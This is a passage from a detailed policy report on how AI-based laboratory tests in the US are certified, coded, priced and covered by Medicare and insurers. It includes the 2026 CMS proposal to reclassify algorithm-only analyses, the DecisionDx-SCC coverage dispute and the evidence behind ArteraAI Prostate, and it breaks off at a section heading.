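| | CLIA | New York | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an outsider review the test before use? | No | Yes for high-risk tests. Others can go on sale first. | No. The laboratory approves the test, and inspectors can check the records later. |
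| Does an outsider examine clinical validity? | The rules do not clearly require it | Yes, in a full review | Inspectors can check the laboratory's validation, but CAP does not approve the evidence for each test |
| Does an outsider examine changes to the model? | Only if an inspector looks at the laboratory's records | Generally, if the change affects the test's procedure or intended use | Only if an inspector looks at the laboratory's records |
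| Is the result public? | Sanctions against laboratories are, but validation results are not | Approval status is, but the evidence usually is not | A laboratory's accreditation is, but the evidence for its tests is not |

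## How an AI test gets a billing code and a Medicare price

A laboratory can sell an AI-based test once it has its federal certificate and, if required, New York's approval. But it will struggle to get insurers to pay unless the test has a billing code, which identifies it on a claim. Medicare then needs a price for the code. A laboratory can get both without proving that the test helps patients. Medicare decides separately whether to cover the test, so a code and a price don't oblige it to pay.

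In a 2026 dispute over prices, CMS proposed to stop treating some AI analyses as laboratory tests. This could weaken the legal argument for keeping them out of FDA review.

### Getting a code

The American Medical Association (AMA), a doctors' organisation, owns CPT, the main set of medical billing codes. Medicare uses CPT as part of a larger set called HCPCS. One category of CPT code, the proprietary laboratory analysis (PLA) code, suits AI-based LDTs well. Each PLA code belongs to one named test and has four digits followed by a U.

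The AMA has few requirements for issuing a code. The test must be on sale in the United States for use on human specimens, and the laboratory or manufacturer that offers it must apply, describing the sample, the method and the kind of result. The AMA does not require evidence that the test improves care. It issues new codes every quarter. Its other main code categories have different requirements.

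| Type of code | Intended for | Evidence the AMA expects |
|---|---|---|
| PLA (four digits and a U) | One company's named laboratory test | The test is on the market and the description is accurate |
| Category I (five digits) | Established services | Widespread use, published evidence that the service works, and FDA authorisation where the law requires it |
| Category III (four digits and a T) | Emerging services | Signs of serious interest, such as a current clinical study |

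A billing code carries little information about a test. CMS's *October 2026 Quarterly Update to the Clinical Laboratory Fee Schedule* (2026) lists 0668U for Avantect, ClearNote Health's blood test for pancreatic cancer. The entry describes an analysis of DNA and sugar molecules, with an "algorithm reported as cancer detected or not detected". Another new code, 0664U, is for Protega, which measures the activity of 13 genes in blood and gives a risk score for scarring in a transplanted kidney. Neither entry gives an error rate or describes the patients whose data the developers used.

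A retrained model could probably keep its old code, since a new version that still reports "detected or not detected" fits the code's description. Medicare claims under that code would then include patients tested with different versions of the model. A researcher who linked those claims to later cancer diagnoses might find that the test had become less accurate, but could not tell from the code whether the model or the patients had changed.

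The code does trigger one useful check. CMS tells the private contractors that process Medicare claims not to pay for tests like these unless the laboratory holds a suitable CLIA certificate. A certificate of registration is enough, so Medicare can pay for an AI-based test before the laboratory's first inspection.

### From a code to a price

Medicare's price list for laboratory tests is the Clinical Laboratory Fee Schedule (CLFS). A new code has no national price at first, so Medicare's regional contractors set their own. CMS tells each contractor to price proprietary codes only for laboratories in its own region. If only one laboratory runs the test, its contractor sets the first price for patients across the country.

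CMS then decides on a national price through a yearly process that includes a public meeting. CMS held the meeting for 2026 prices on 27 June 2025. It has two methods:

1. In a crosswalk, CMS matches the new test to one or more existing tests that it considers comparable, and copies their price.
2. In gapfilling, which CMS uses when it finds no good match, the contractors work out a price from the laboratory's charges and discounts, the resources the test needs, what other insurers pay and the prices of similar tests. CMS normally takes the median of the contractors' figures. If only one contractor has priced the test, that contractor's figure is effectively the national price.

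A crosswalk is a reasonable way to price a chemical test, because two tests that use the same equipment and reagents probably cost about the same to run. It is much less reliable for AI. Suppose CMS matched the prostate test described earlier to an existing test that measures gene activity in a tumour. Both help doctors judge the same cancer, but the AI test could get a price based on chemistry it does not use. The gene test requires a laboratory to extract and measure RNA from each patient's tissue, while the AI test requires a scan and a few minutes of computing, after a developer has spent years collecting slides and outcomes.

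CMS has come to a similar view. Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS Drops a Bomb on top of AI Lab Policy (OPPS Rule)* (2026) reports that the agency used to look for a match based on the laboratory methods named in a code's description, such as sequencing. CMS now considers such comparisons inappropriate for an entirely computer-based service. It also complains that companies give it little information about their algorithms' costs because they consider the details proprietary. Gapfilling doesn't solve this, since contractors need the same information.

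Accuracy has no formal role in either method. If CMS matches two AI tests to the same older test, both AI tests get the same price, even if one misses twice as many cancers as the other.

### The median of what private insurers pay

After a test has been on the market for a while, Medicare is supposed to pay roughly what private insurers pay. The Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014 (PAMA) requires many laboratories to report each price private insurers paid for a test and how many tests they paid for at that price. CMS then calculates the weighted median, which is the middle price when every test is listed in order of price.

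Suppose private insurers paid for 600 prostate scores:

| Price | Tests at this price | Tests at this price or less |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100 | 100 |
| $700 | 300 | 400 |
| $900 | 200 | 600 |

The 300th and 301st of the 600 payments are both $700, so the median, which Medicare would pay, is $700. The average is higher, about $733. If the insurers who paid $900 had paid $2,000, the average would rise to $1,100 but the median would still be $700. The number of tests at each price affects the median more. If those insurers had bought 500 tests at $900 instead of 200, the median would be $900.

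The calculation leaves out claims that insurers refused to pay. If insurers had rejected another 700 claims for the same test and CMS counted those as payments of $0, more than half of the 1,300 payments would be zero, and so would the median. Because CMS excludes them, the price stays at $700. A high Medicare price is therefore poor evidence that insurers in general think a test is useful.

Congress has repeatedly delayed the cuts this system would cause. A February 2026 law required laboratories to report, between May and July 2026, the payments they received in the first half of 2025. It also bars CMS from cutting an established test's price by more than 15% a year from January 2027. If Medicare paid $1,000 for a test whose median reported payment was $700, the price would fall to $850 in the first year, $722.50 in the second and $700 in the third.

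CMS published preliminary cuts to Medicare lab payment rates in September 2026. *Trump administration sets preliminary cuts to Medicare lab reimbursement rates* (Kelly, 2026) reports a warning from the American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA) that steep annual reductions would threaten patients' access to tests. ACLA represents the companies that would lose revenue, but its concern is plausible because labs can stop offering unprofitable tests.

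### Advanced diagnostic laboratory tests

PAMA also created a more generous category, the advanced diagnostic laboratory test (ADLT). Medicare must already cover the test, and only one laboratory may offer it. The laboratory cannot sell the test for use by other laboratories. The test must also qualify in one of two ways:

- It analyses several DNA, RNA or protein markers and uses an algorithm to predict whether an individual patient will develop a condition or respond to a treatment. It must give new diagnostic information that no other test provides.
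- The FDA has cleared or approved it.

Medicare pays the laboratory's own list price for roughly the test's first nine months in the category. CMS then switches to the weighted median and updates it every year, whereas it is supposed to update most other tests every three years. As some protection against inflated list prices, the laboratory has to repay any amount above 130% of the median. With a list price of $1,200 and a median of $700, the limit would be $910, so the laboratory would owe Medicare $290 for each test.

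The single-laboratory condition gives companies a reason to keep a model to themselves. A company that supplies its model to other laboratories gives up the chance of ADLT status and also risks FDA action over the software. Requiring customers to send in their samples avoids both problems, but then no outside laboratory can run the model and notice its mistakes.

A model that reads tissue slides is a poor fit for the first way of qualifying for ADLT status, because it analyzes the appearance of tissue rather than measuring DNA, RNA or protein. Its maker might need FDA clearance to get the higher initial payment. ADLT status may therefore be one of the few reasons for such a company to seek an FDA review it could otherwise avoid.

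### The proposal to call some tests software

On 7 July 2026 CMS published its proposed rule on hospital outpatient payments for 2027. In it, CMS proposed to change its name for software that supports clinical decisions through algorithmic analysis from "Software as a Service" to "Software as a Medical Service" (SaMS). The general SaMS policy covered 36 codes, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), and a separate part of the rule dealt with analyses of laboratory data.

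*CMS Publishes Federal Register Rules for Software as a Medical Service* (2026), a post on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, describes the laboratory part in detail and places it on pages 41925 to 41927 of the Federal Register. A consultant writes the blog, and ChatGPT produced much of the commentary, so the post's quotations from CMS are more reliable than its interpretations.

CMS's argument has four steps:

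1. Many familiar tests combine laboratory work with an algorithm, but companies have begun to sell "distinct algorithmic analyses alone".
2. Once a laboratory has sequenced a patient's genes, software could reanalyse the data "an infinite number of times" to answer different questions.
3. Sequencing requires a CLIA-certified laboratory, but "any non-regulated entity" with the right software could do the later analysis.
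4. The later analysis is therefore not a clinical diagnostic laboratory test, the legal category that the CLFS covers. CMS would treat it as one of the "other diagnostic tests" that Medicare can pay for.

CMS proposed to move ten existing codes off the CLFS. Nine were PLA codes. Most of these were for analyses of digital tissue slides, including tests that predict whether a cancer will return or respond to treatment, and others were for analyses of RNA data that a laboratory had already produced. The tenth was CPT 81416, for sequencing the genes of a patient's relative as a comparison. Discoveries in Health Policy suggests that CMS chose 81416 by mistake, because that code covers sequencing done in a laboratory. The neighbouring code 81417, for reanalysing genes that a laboratory has already sequenced, fits CMS's argument much better.

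CMS also wanted new analyses of this kind to go straight into the outpatient system instead of onto the CLFS, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The outpatient rule covers only hospital patients, but CMS made a parallel proposal in its physician payment rule later in July. According to McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways*, Medicare would pay for "algorithm-only laboratory services" under the physician fee schedule.

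The AMA may have encouraged the change. In early 2026 it began issuing Category III codes for AI analyses of laboratory data. Discoveries in Health Policy describes this as a cause of the proposal, because CMS already handles Category III codes in its outpatient rules. This is plausible, but CMS also had its own reasons to be unhappy with the CLFS.

### What the change would do to prices

PAMA requires CMS to use crosswalks, gapfilling and private insurers' payments to price clinical diagnostic laboratory tests. CMS cannot choose a different method just because an algorithm is cheap to run. The requirement does not apply if the analysis is not a laboratory test. Discoveries in Health Policy argues that avoiding the requirement was the main purpose of the reclassification, and that a court would probably not uphold it.

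CMS planned to keep payments close to their existing level in 2027. It would put the ten codes into temporary groups for new technology, each of which pays the midpoint of a range of costs. A test priced at $680 might go into the group for $601 to $700 and get $650.50. CMS would mark the codes with a new label, O1, which allows hospitals to bill for them separately. It also asked whether to pay less when a hospital bills for several such analyses on one claim, according to MedDeviceGuide, a trade site.

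CMS has not explained how it would set prices after this temporary period. Medicare's other payment systems mostly estimate the staff time, equipment and supplies that a service uses. Running a trained model on one more patient may use almost none of these, but a price based only on that cost would not cover the developer's slides, clinical studies and staff. CMS could instead look at the subscription or per-use fees that hospitals often pay for software, but it distrusts those fees because a company could raise its own to get a higher Medicare price.

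The physician fee schedule would also fit these tests poorly. It prices most services in relative value units, which measure the clinician's work, the practice's costs and malpractice insurance. One unit is worth $32.63 in 2027, according to Kent's *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*. A $700 AI score would need about 21.5 units, even though it may involve only a few minutes of a doctor's time.

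Patients pay nothing towards a test on the CLFS, but they generally pay 20% of the price under the other two systems. For a $700 test, that is $140, unless they have extra insurance. The outpatient system must also be budget-neutral, so higher spending on AI analyses could lower payments for other hospital services.

### The objections

Laboratory groups broadly opposed the proposal, according to Discoveries in Health Policy. AABB (2026), the blood and biotherapies association, asked CMS not to finalise it and warned that it could shift costs to patients and providers. The charge to patients makes this objection hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that an AI analysis is a laboratory test. Congress could remove the charge without settling that question.

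The objection to CMS's reasoning is more important. Much ordinary laboratory work already happens on computers. When a laboratory sequences a tumour, for example, software has to find the mutations in the raw data before anyone can report them. Discoveries in Health Policy argues that using a computer cannot disqualify an analysis from being a laboratory test. It proposes asking instead whether a validated analysis has been ordered for a particular patient and the result will be reported for use in that patient's care.

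This is a good answer to CMS's claim that unregulated companies could do the analysis. An unregulated company could also buy a microscope and examine tissue, but it would need a CLIA certificate to report the results for patient care. Being technically able to do the analysis outside a laboratory doesn't settle whether the law allows it.

A better argument for CMS would be that a company that receives only a stored file has no specimen to examine. But in its separate CLIA request, the agency was still asking the public whether such companies need certificates.

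Discoveries in Health Policy reports that the College of American Pathologists and the AMA's code panel treat these analyses as laboratory work and want more proof of CLIA compliance. The blog also suggests that CMS has been collecting data on what private insurers pay for some of the ten codes, which it would have no reason to do unless the codes were for laboratory tests.

CMS's argument about prices is stronger. The Clinical Laboratory Fee Schedule (CLFS) works badly for a service whose main cost is developing a model, and companies that keep their costs secret make the problem worse. These problems support a new pricing method, which Congress could create without declaring that the service is not a laboratory test.

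### The final rules

CMS finalised the outpatient rule on 3 November 2026 and announced the final physician rule the next day. It is unconfirmed whether either rule adopted, changed or dropped the laboratory part of the proposal, so the ten codes will not necessarily leave the CLFS in January 2027.

We can't infer the answer from news coverage of the rules. Muoio (2026) reported in Fierce Healthcare that the major outpatient policies that industry opposed survived in a moderated form, but the headline was about hospital drug discounts and payments that depend on where patients receive care. CMS did change some of its other July proposals. Kent notes that it had planned to halve the payment for the lower-priced service when a doctor bills for an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, but settled on a 20% cut.

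Readers can use CMS's payment files for 2027 to check whether the agency adopted the outpatient proposal unchanged. If it did, the ten codes will have the O1 label in the hospital file and will no longer have a price on the CLFS.

### What this could mean for FDA review and CLIA

The July proposal matters even if CMS dropped it, because CMS runs CLIA and wrote in the proposal that some AI analyses do not need a certified laboratory. The companies that sell these analyses have relied on the idea that they do. Judge Jordan's 2025 ruling protected work done within a clinical laboratory. If an analysis doesn't need a laboratory, the FDA could argue that the ruling doesn't apply and that the model is diagnostic software.

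A company could reasonably reply that CMS was interpreting Medicare payment law, which does not define a medical device, and that CMS's view would not bind a court in a dispute with the FDA. The company could also cite Jordan's comparison with a radiologist, who provides a service without a clinical laboratory, and the name CMS gave its new category, Software as a Medical *Service*.

The name probably wouldn't help the company much, because much of the software in the general SaMS category reaches hospitals through licences, subscriptions or per-use fees, which makes it look like a product. The comparison with a radiologist is also weak if no professional is involved until the hospital receives the score. The company's position would be weakest if it handled no specimens and had no certified laboratory. A company that ran its model in its own certified laboratory could still point to its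 staff and validation records, even if Medicare paid for the test as software.

Leaving CLIA would have more immediate effects, because a data-only company would no longer have to follow CLIA's rules on validation, daily controls and inspections. Medicare's contractors check for a CLIA certificate only when a code is on CMS's list of laboratory tests, so CMS would probably have to remove that check before it could pay such a company directly.

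Patients would have the least protection if CMS treated an analysis as software while the FDA continued to leave it alone as part of a laboratory service. Neither agency would then examine the model, and the only government check left might be Medicare's coverage decision. This could happen unintentionally, because each agency would be applying its own law and could assume that the other was responsible.

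If the FDA decided that the software was a device that needed authorisation, the company might have to stop selling it until it passed review. The company could also lose its Medicare income, because Medicare generally does not cover devices that lack required FDA authorisation.

Companies could try to avoid both outcomes by adding laboratory work. CMS aimed its proposal at algorithmic analyses "alone" and did not object to tests that combine an algorithm with chemistry or sequencing. A company that analyses existing slides could ask hospitals for a piece of tissue, then cut and stain a new slide in its own laboratory. The test would look more like a traditional laboratory test and might stay on the CLFS. It would also take longer, cost more and use up tissue that the patient might need for another test. The model's score might be no more accurate.

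## How Medicare contractors and insurers decide what to cover

A laboratory can get a federal certificate, a billing code and a Medicare price for a test without proving to any outsider that the test is clinically valid, meaning that its result corresponds to a patient's disease. New York requires that proof only for some tests. The first outsiders to examine clinical validity are therefore often the private contractors that process Medicare claims, or insurers.

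Medicare contractors and insurers also examine clinical utility, which the FDA mostly does not assess. Bruce Document Blog (2016) reproduces answers that MolDX, the Medicare programme for assessing molecular tests, gave to laboratories. MolDX explained that FDA approval establishes analytical and clinical validity, but Medicare coverage also requires clinical utility.

### The "reasonable and necessary" standard

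The Social Security Act generally bars Medicare from paying for anything that is not "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness or injury, but it does not define "reasonable and necessary." A test must also fall into a benefit category that Congress has created. The doctor treating the patient must order the test and use the result to manage a specific medical problem.

These conditions can rule out an AI-based test no matter how accurate it is. The programme's manual, Palmetto GBA's *Molecular Diagnostic Program (MolDX®) Coverage, Coding, and Pricing Standards and Requirements* (2025), lists tests that Medicare may have to exclude, including tests for the risk of developing a disease and, unless a law specifically provides for them, screening tests for people without symptoms. The prostate score described earlier avoids these exclusions because doctors use it to choose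 treatment for men who already have cancer.

CMS can decide coverage for the whole country, but it leaves most decisions about individual tests to its regional contractors. A contractor's formal policy, called a local coverage determination (LCD), applies throughout its region. The laboratory's location usually determines which contractor decides, so if a Florida patient's sample goes to a laboratory in Phoenix, Arizona's contractor decides whether to pay. If only one laboratory runs a test, one contractor can therefore decide coverage for the whole country, as it can with a new test's first price.

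### How MolDX assesses a test

Palmetto GBA, the contractor for seven southeastern states, runs MolDX. Three other contractors also use it, which brings the total to 28 states, including California but not New York, Texas, Florida or Pennsylvania. Within its scope the default is refusal: Medicare does not pay for a test until a policy or a published article identifies it as covered. A new AI-based test would usually go through these steps:

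1. The laboratory registers the test online and gets a Z-Code, an identifier for that laboratory's version of the test. MolDX replies within two weeks of a valid submission. It may tell the laboratory to hold its Medicare claims until it has passed a technical assessment.
2. The laboratory sends a dossier of evidence.
3. MolDX staff and outside experts judge analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility. They also apply criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention known as ACCE, which add ethical, legal and social questions.
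4. If the test passes, MolDX adds it to a file that it sends to the contractors every week. They use the Z-Code to decide which claims to pay, and they do not pay for tests done before the approval took effect.

The third step is easier if an LCD already sets out criteria for tests of that kind, because MolDX then only has to decide whether the new test meets them. Otherwise it may have to write a new policy. It has 60 days to check that a request is complete, but the manual sets no deadline for a draft policy. After publishing a draft, the contractor holds an open meeting, takes written comments for 45 days, responds to them in the final policy and waits at least another 45 days before applying it. A laboratory that is denied coverage can ask for reconsideration, but only with new published evidence.

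Palmetto GBA's *Technical Assessment Submission Checklist and Questionnaire* (2025) requires a laboratory to send its complete analytical and clinical validation documents, sample reports and, where applicable, peer-reviewed papers on patients like those who will take the test. A one-page summary must explain who should have the test, when and why, and how the result changes what doctors do or improves patients' health. The laboratory must also send any written questions from New York or the FDA, with its answers, so MolDX can see which weaknesses another reviewer noticed.

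Clinical utility would probably be the hardest part to prove for the prostate test, because validation documents alone would not show that the score led doctors to make better decisions.

### What MolDX asks about a model

The checklist's first question is whether the result depends on a novel or proprietary technology or algorithm. If so, the laboratory must describe the test's clinical validity and utility on a separate form. The form has a sheet for the expected and observed result of every sample. This is more useful than a summary percentage because a reviewer can see which samples the model got wrong.

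MolDX also defines when an algorithm counts as a meaningful part of a test. The algorithm must require a computer, its output must be all or part of the test result, and the laboratory must be unable to get a similar result without it. Its input must include data from the patient's sample. If the algorithm adds to a result the laboratory already has, the calculation must be reasonable and necessary in its own right. A company that wanted to sell ten scores from the same sequencing data would therefore have to justify each one.

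The checklist has no questions about training data, software versions or retraining. The validation documents may cover some of this, and reviewers can ask for more, but New York asks more specific questions about where a model's data came from. When a laboratory revises a test that has already passed, MolDX can ask for a summary of the change, new sample reports and updated validation documents. "Substantial changes" may require a full new dossier. The checklist has no guidance on whether retraining a model is substantial, and MolDX would probably learn of retraining only if the laboratory reported it.

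It is also unclear how well the programme fits models that analyse slides. Like the rules for advanced diagnostic laboratory tests, the manual defines a molecular test by what it detects, such as DNA, RNA, proteins or chromosomes. A scanned slide could still meet the definition of an algorithm's input.

### How DecisionDx-SCC lost its coverage

Cutaneous squamous cell carcinoma is the second most common skin cancer. It rarely spreads but can kill when it does. DecisionDx-SCC, from the Texas company Castle Biosciences, measures the activity of 34 genes in the tumour, plus six control genes. A neural network uses the 34 genes to classify each tumour as having a low, moderate or high risk of spreading within three years. The result can help a doctor decide whether a patient needs scans, closer follow-up or radiation after surgery.

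Castle applied to MolDX in June 2020. Monzon's (2020) request for the company, *DecisionDx-SCC (ZBBLD) submission request*, lists a laboratory validation report, inspection results, one published validation study and three papers on clinical utility. Castle also enclosed a draft of the coverage policy it wanted. No item on the list is specifically about the neural network, though the validation report may describe it.

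According to Castle Biosciences' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the company ran the test in two laboratories under different Medicare contractors, and the contractors treated it differently.

| Date | Pittsburgh laboratory (contractor: Novitas) | Phoenix laboratory (contractor: Noridian, using MolDX) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | Castle submits its dossier |
| April 2022 | Coverage begins after a review of the evidence | |
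| June 2022 | Draft policy would end coverage | |
| June 2023 | Final policy would end coverage in July | Draft policy against coverage |
| July 2023 | Novitas suspends the policy, then proposes a nearly identical one | Public meeting |
| July 2024 | CMS gives Novitas more time | Final policy against coverage, effective 18 August |
| January 2025 | New final policy against coverage, effective 24 April | |

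Medicare could keep paying for the tests after MolDX refused because most of them came from Pittsburgh. Each test cost $8,500, according to TipRanks' *Castle Bio (NASDAQ:CSTL) Soars after Novitas Drops Key Coverage Proposal*.

The contractors' main objection was that the test did not clearly add to what doctors already knew from features such as the tumour's size and depth, which they use to estimate the risk of spread. At the public meeting transcribed in Noridian's *MolDX* (2023), Barry Whites, speaking for the contractor, accepted that the test could separate higher-risk tumours from lower-risk ones. But it was unclear how doctors should combine the result with those features, or how it should change treatment. Whites also objected that the published studies did not cover the patients for whom Castle proposed the test.

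MolDX kept this position in its final policy, quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy's *MolDx Nixes Coverage of Castle Squamous Stratification Test* (2024). MolDX called the evidence on choosing patients for radiation "promising" but noted that nearly all the patients studied were white, although the cancer is more likely to spread in patients of colour. Some commenters had pointed out that CMS had classified DecisionDx-SCC as an advanced diagnostic laboratory test, the category with more generous pricing. In reply, MolDX called the idea that this status established a test's medical appropriateness "false and wholly without merit".

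Castle disagreed with much of this. Matthew Goldberg, a senior vice president, told the meeting that at least 30% of patients whose cancer spreads have low-stage tumours at diagnosis, so existing methods miss many of them. He stressed that doctors should use the test to supplement staging, not replace it. Aaron Farberg, a dermatologist who had been a paid adviser to Castle but said he was not paid for his comments, argued that the contractor had overlooked papers showing how to match treatment to the result. The contractor had dismissed his 2020 paper as out of date because the guidelines had since divided high-risk tumours into high-risk and very-high-risk. He blamed the contractor's three-year delay for the paper being out of date.

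The complaint about delay is fair, but it doesn't show that the test adds anything to the newer categories. After the final decision, Castle pointed to two 2024 studies, according to Bruce Document Blog (2024). One found that adding the test to staging improved predictions of spread, and the other found that the test could identify the patients who benefit most from radiation. The second study compared similar patients who did and did not have radiation. This is useful evidence, but doctors may have chosen radiation for reasons the researchers could not see, so a randomised trial would be more convincing.

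*Limitations of the commercially available gene expression test* (2024), by researchers outside Castle, found that cancers in Castle's data had spread more often than the national average and that the company presented some accuracy figures inconsistently. Some of the difference in spread rates is expected because the test is for high-risk patients. But if fewer tumours spread in ordinary practice, a smaller share of the test's high-risk results will be correct.

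Novitas also found too little evidence of clinical utility. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Novitas LCD for Oncology* (2025) argues that Novitas took three years to reach decisions it could have made in about six months. DC Journal reported that Novitas then postponed the start date from 23 February to 24 April 2025 without explanation.

#### The effect on sales

Castle Biosciences delivered 3,510 DecisionDx-SCC reports in 2021 and 16,348 in 2024. The total rose slightly to 17,294 in 2025, despite the loss of coverage in April (Castle Biosciences, 2026). In the last quarter of 2025, the company delivered 3,971 reports, 8% fewer than a year earlier. It attributed the drop to the coverage change and a shift in its sales efforts.

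Revenue suffered more than use did. Castle's total revenue grew by 4% in 2025, but by 34% excluding DecisionDx-SCC and IDgenetix, a psychiatric test that the company discontinued in May. Because the 34% figure excludes both tests, the comparison overstates the damage from DecisionDx-SCC alone.

Medicare still did not cover the test in November 2026. In July 2025, Castle had asked Novitas and MolDX to reconsider, and both accepted the requests as valid, which meant only that they would look at the new evidence. The company announced another study in September 2026 in *JAAD Publication Shows Improved Performance of DecisionDx®-SCC* (Castle Biosciences, 2026). *What Castle Biosciences (CSTL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Bannon, 2026) reports that chief executive Derek Maetzold thought a draft policy could appear within two quarters but had nothing formal to report. Castle assumes no Medicare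 coverage in its plans until 2028. Even so, its revenue from the test beat its expectations in the third quarter of 2026.

### Clinical guidelines as a gate

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centres, publishes treatment guidelines that insurers often use to decide what is standard care. In its 2022 and 2023 drafts, Novitas proposed basing its coverage of cancer biomarker tests on reviews in the NCCN guidelines and two genetic databases, ClinGen and OncoKB.

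That rule would have ruled out coverage of DecisionDx-SCC without anyone at Novitas assessing the studies. According to Castle, the two databases do not review gene-expression tests at all, and the NCCN had not yet reviewed this one. Patient groups also objected. FORCE (2023) argued in a joint letter that the law requires a contractor to summarise the evidence it has considered, and that Novitas had only evaluated other organisations' databases. The final policy no longer makes coverage depend on the databases, although Novitas can still use them as evidence, according to CAP's *Advocacy Win*.

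Guidelines are a reasonable source of expert opinion but a poor substitute for examining a model. The experts who write them rely mainly on published studies, which the test's maker often pays for, and a recommendation may not specify a software version. A panel can also take years to consider a new or unusual test. When a panel revises its risk categories, as the NCCN did for this cancer, older studies may no longer be relevant to the question payers are asking.

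### Private insurers and state laws

Private insurers ask similar questions. Providence Health Plan reviews the analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility of tests that its policies do not name individually. Triple-S, a Puerto Rico insurer, looks for an improvement in the "net health outcome", meaning benefits minus harms. A company can show this directly, with a trial in which patients who have the test do better. It can also show it indirectly, with evidence that the test is accurate, that doctors change treatment because of it, and that the new treatment works better. The indirect case fails if the evidence of accuracy is weak, and Triple-S rejected one skin-lesion test for this reason.

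Insurers can reach different conclusions from the same literature. Humana's *Gene Expression Profiling for Cancer Indications* lists DecisionDx-SCC among tests with insufficient evidence, partly because widely used guidelines do not support them. It also lists Castle's melanoma test, DecisionDx-Melanoma, which Medicare's contractors cover for patients who meet their criteria.

Some states limit when insurers can refuse to cover a test. Illinois passed the first broad law on biomarker coverage in 2021, and more than a dozen other states have followed. These laws typically require state-regulated insurers to cover a biomarker test when medical and scientific evidence supports it. Accepted support usually includes FDA clearance or approval, a Medicare coverage policy, or a recognised clinical guideline. The laws do not apply to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical claims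 themselves, because federal law exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

A favourable Medicare decision can therefore oblige private insurers to pay as well, so a MolDX assessment that wrongly favours a test could affect coverage well beyond Medicare. The laws add no new review of the evidence. They also leave room for dispute over whether an AI score from a tissue image is a biomarker.

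### Whether payers make premarket review unnecessary

The Medicare contractors asked whether DecisionDx-SCC's predictions help patients, whereas the FDA might well have authorised the test on evidence that it predicts spread. Payers can also make a test unprofitable by ending coverage. Interpace planned to stop offering PancraGEN, a test for pancreatic cysts, when the same Novitas policy ended its coverage, according to Discoveries in Health Policy. Arnold & Porter sees payer assessments like MolDX's as one existing check that could supplement CLIA in a future system.

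Coverage decisions come too late to replace premarket review. Castle delivered more than 33,000 DecisionDx-SCC reports from 2022 to 2024, before Novitas made its final decision. Either Medicare spent those years paying for a test of unproven benefit, or the contractors were wrong and patients are now losing access to a useful one. Castle could keep selling the test in either case, and thousands of patients received it after coverage ended.

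The public also sees little of the reasoning behind most assessments. When a test passes a technical assessment under an existing policy, MolDX publishes the result but does not routinely publish the dossier, so a doctor may learn that Medicare covers an AI-based test without learning how often the test is wrong. By contrast, the final MolDX policy on DecisionDx-SCC cites 83 sources and comes with a long response to comments, so outsiders can dispute its reasoning.

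Payers also control only payment. They cannot order a laboratory to withdraw a faulty model, correct old reports or warn patients already treated on the basis of those reports. The payment controls are imperfect too. In February 2026 CMS asked for ideas on reducing fraud in genetic and molecular testing, according to Open Minds' *CMS Request For Information (RFI) Related To Comprehensive Regulations* (2026).

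Tests that patients pay for themselves do not go through this review, because a laboratory can charge patients directly without a Z-Code or a dossier. Screening tests are especially likely to be sold this way, since Medicare generally cannot cover them without a specific law. An outside check on clinical validity is also most important for screening tests, because most of their positive results can be false.

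## Three AI tests that went on sale before an FDA decision

Some companies take a test to the FDA even though they can already sell it without review. KidneyIntelX, Galleri and ArteraAI Prostate all went on sale as LDTs without an FDA decision. Laboratories rarely have to publish the evidence behind an LDT, so these three tests offer an unusual chance to see what FDA review adds.

| Test | What it is for | First sold as an LDT | Application to the FDA | FDA decision |
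|---|---|---|---|---|
| KidneyIntelX | Estimating the risk of kidney decline in people with diabetes | About September 2020 | 26 August 2020 | Authorised 29 June 2023 |
| Galleri | Screening for many cancers at once | Mid-2021 | 29 January 2026 | None by early December 2026 |
| ArteraAI Prostate | Estimating the risk that prostate cancer will spread | By early 2023 | 25 November 2024 | Authorised 31 July 2025 |

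Doctors could order KidneyIntelX for almost three years before the FDA ruled on it, and ArteraAI Prostate for at least two. Galleri has been on sale for more than five years. For Galleri and ArteraAI Prostate, the version in the FDA application differs from the one in the main studies.

### How ArteraAI Prostate works

ArteraAI Prostate, from the California company Artera, uses biopsy images to estimate how likely a man's prostate cancer is to spread. *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning on randomized phase III clinical trials* (Esteva, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers cut slide images into small patches and trained a model to recognise altered copies of the same patch, without giving it a list of features to look for. This method, called self-supervised learning, needs no diagnoses or outcomes. To do the task well, the model has to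 learn to summarise each patch's appearance as a list of numbers.

A second step combined those numbers with the man's age, tumour stage, Gleason score (a pathologist's grade for how abnormal the tissue looks) and level of PSA, a blood protein that often rises with prostate cancer. The model learned which combinations tended to come before a bad outcome.

The researchers trained and tested the model on data from five randomised trials of radiation treatment. They had slides for 5,654 of the 7,764 men in those trials, and half of the men had at least 11.4 years of follow-up. On patients held back from training, the model's area under the curve was 9.2% to 14.6% higher than that of the NCCN's standard risk groups, depending on the outcome. Area under the curve is roughly how often a model gives a higher score to a patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who doesn't. The held-back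 patients came from the same five trials, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the model works in other hospitals.

Doctors cannot tell from a risk score whether to add hormone therapy, because a high-risk man may not respond to it. In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict the benefit of the therapy. They locked the model, then tested it on 1,594 men from RTOG 9408, a trial that had randomly assigned men to radiation alone or radiation with four months of hormone therapy.

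The model classed 543 of the men as likely to benefit. Among them, hormone therapy cut the risk of distant metastasis, the spread of cancer to other parts of the body, by about two-thirds (hazard ratio 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.63). After 15 years, the share of these men with metastases was 10.5 percentage points lower with hormone therapy, so doctors would need to treat about 10 of them to prevent one metastasis. Among the other 1,051 men, the difference was 0.5 points, so doctors would need to treat about 200 to prevent one.

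This is good evidence, because random assignment made the men who had hormone therapy similar to those who did not. It is weaker support for withholding treatment, because the hazard ratio in the second group was 0.92 with a confidence interval of 0.59 to 1.43, so the trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit for those men.

Artera was selling the test from its own laboratory by early 2023. By 2024 the test had a billing code (0376U), a national Medicare price of about $700 and a place in the NCCN's prostate cancer guidelines, but it did not have FDA authorisation.

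### The narrower test that the FDA authorised

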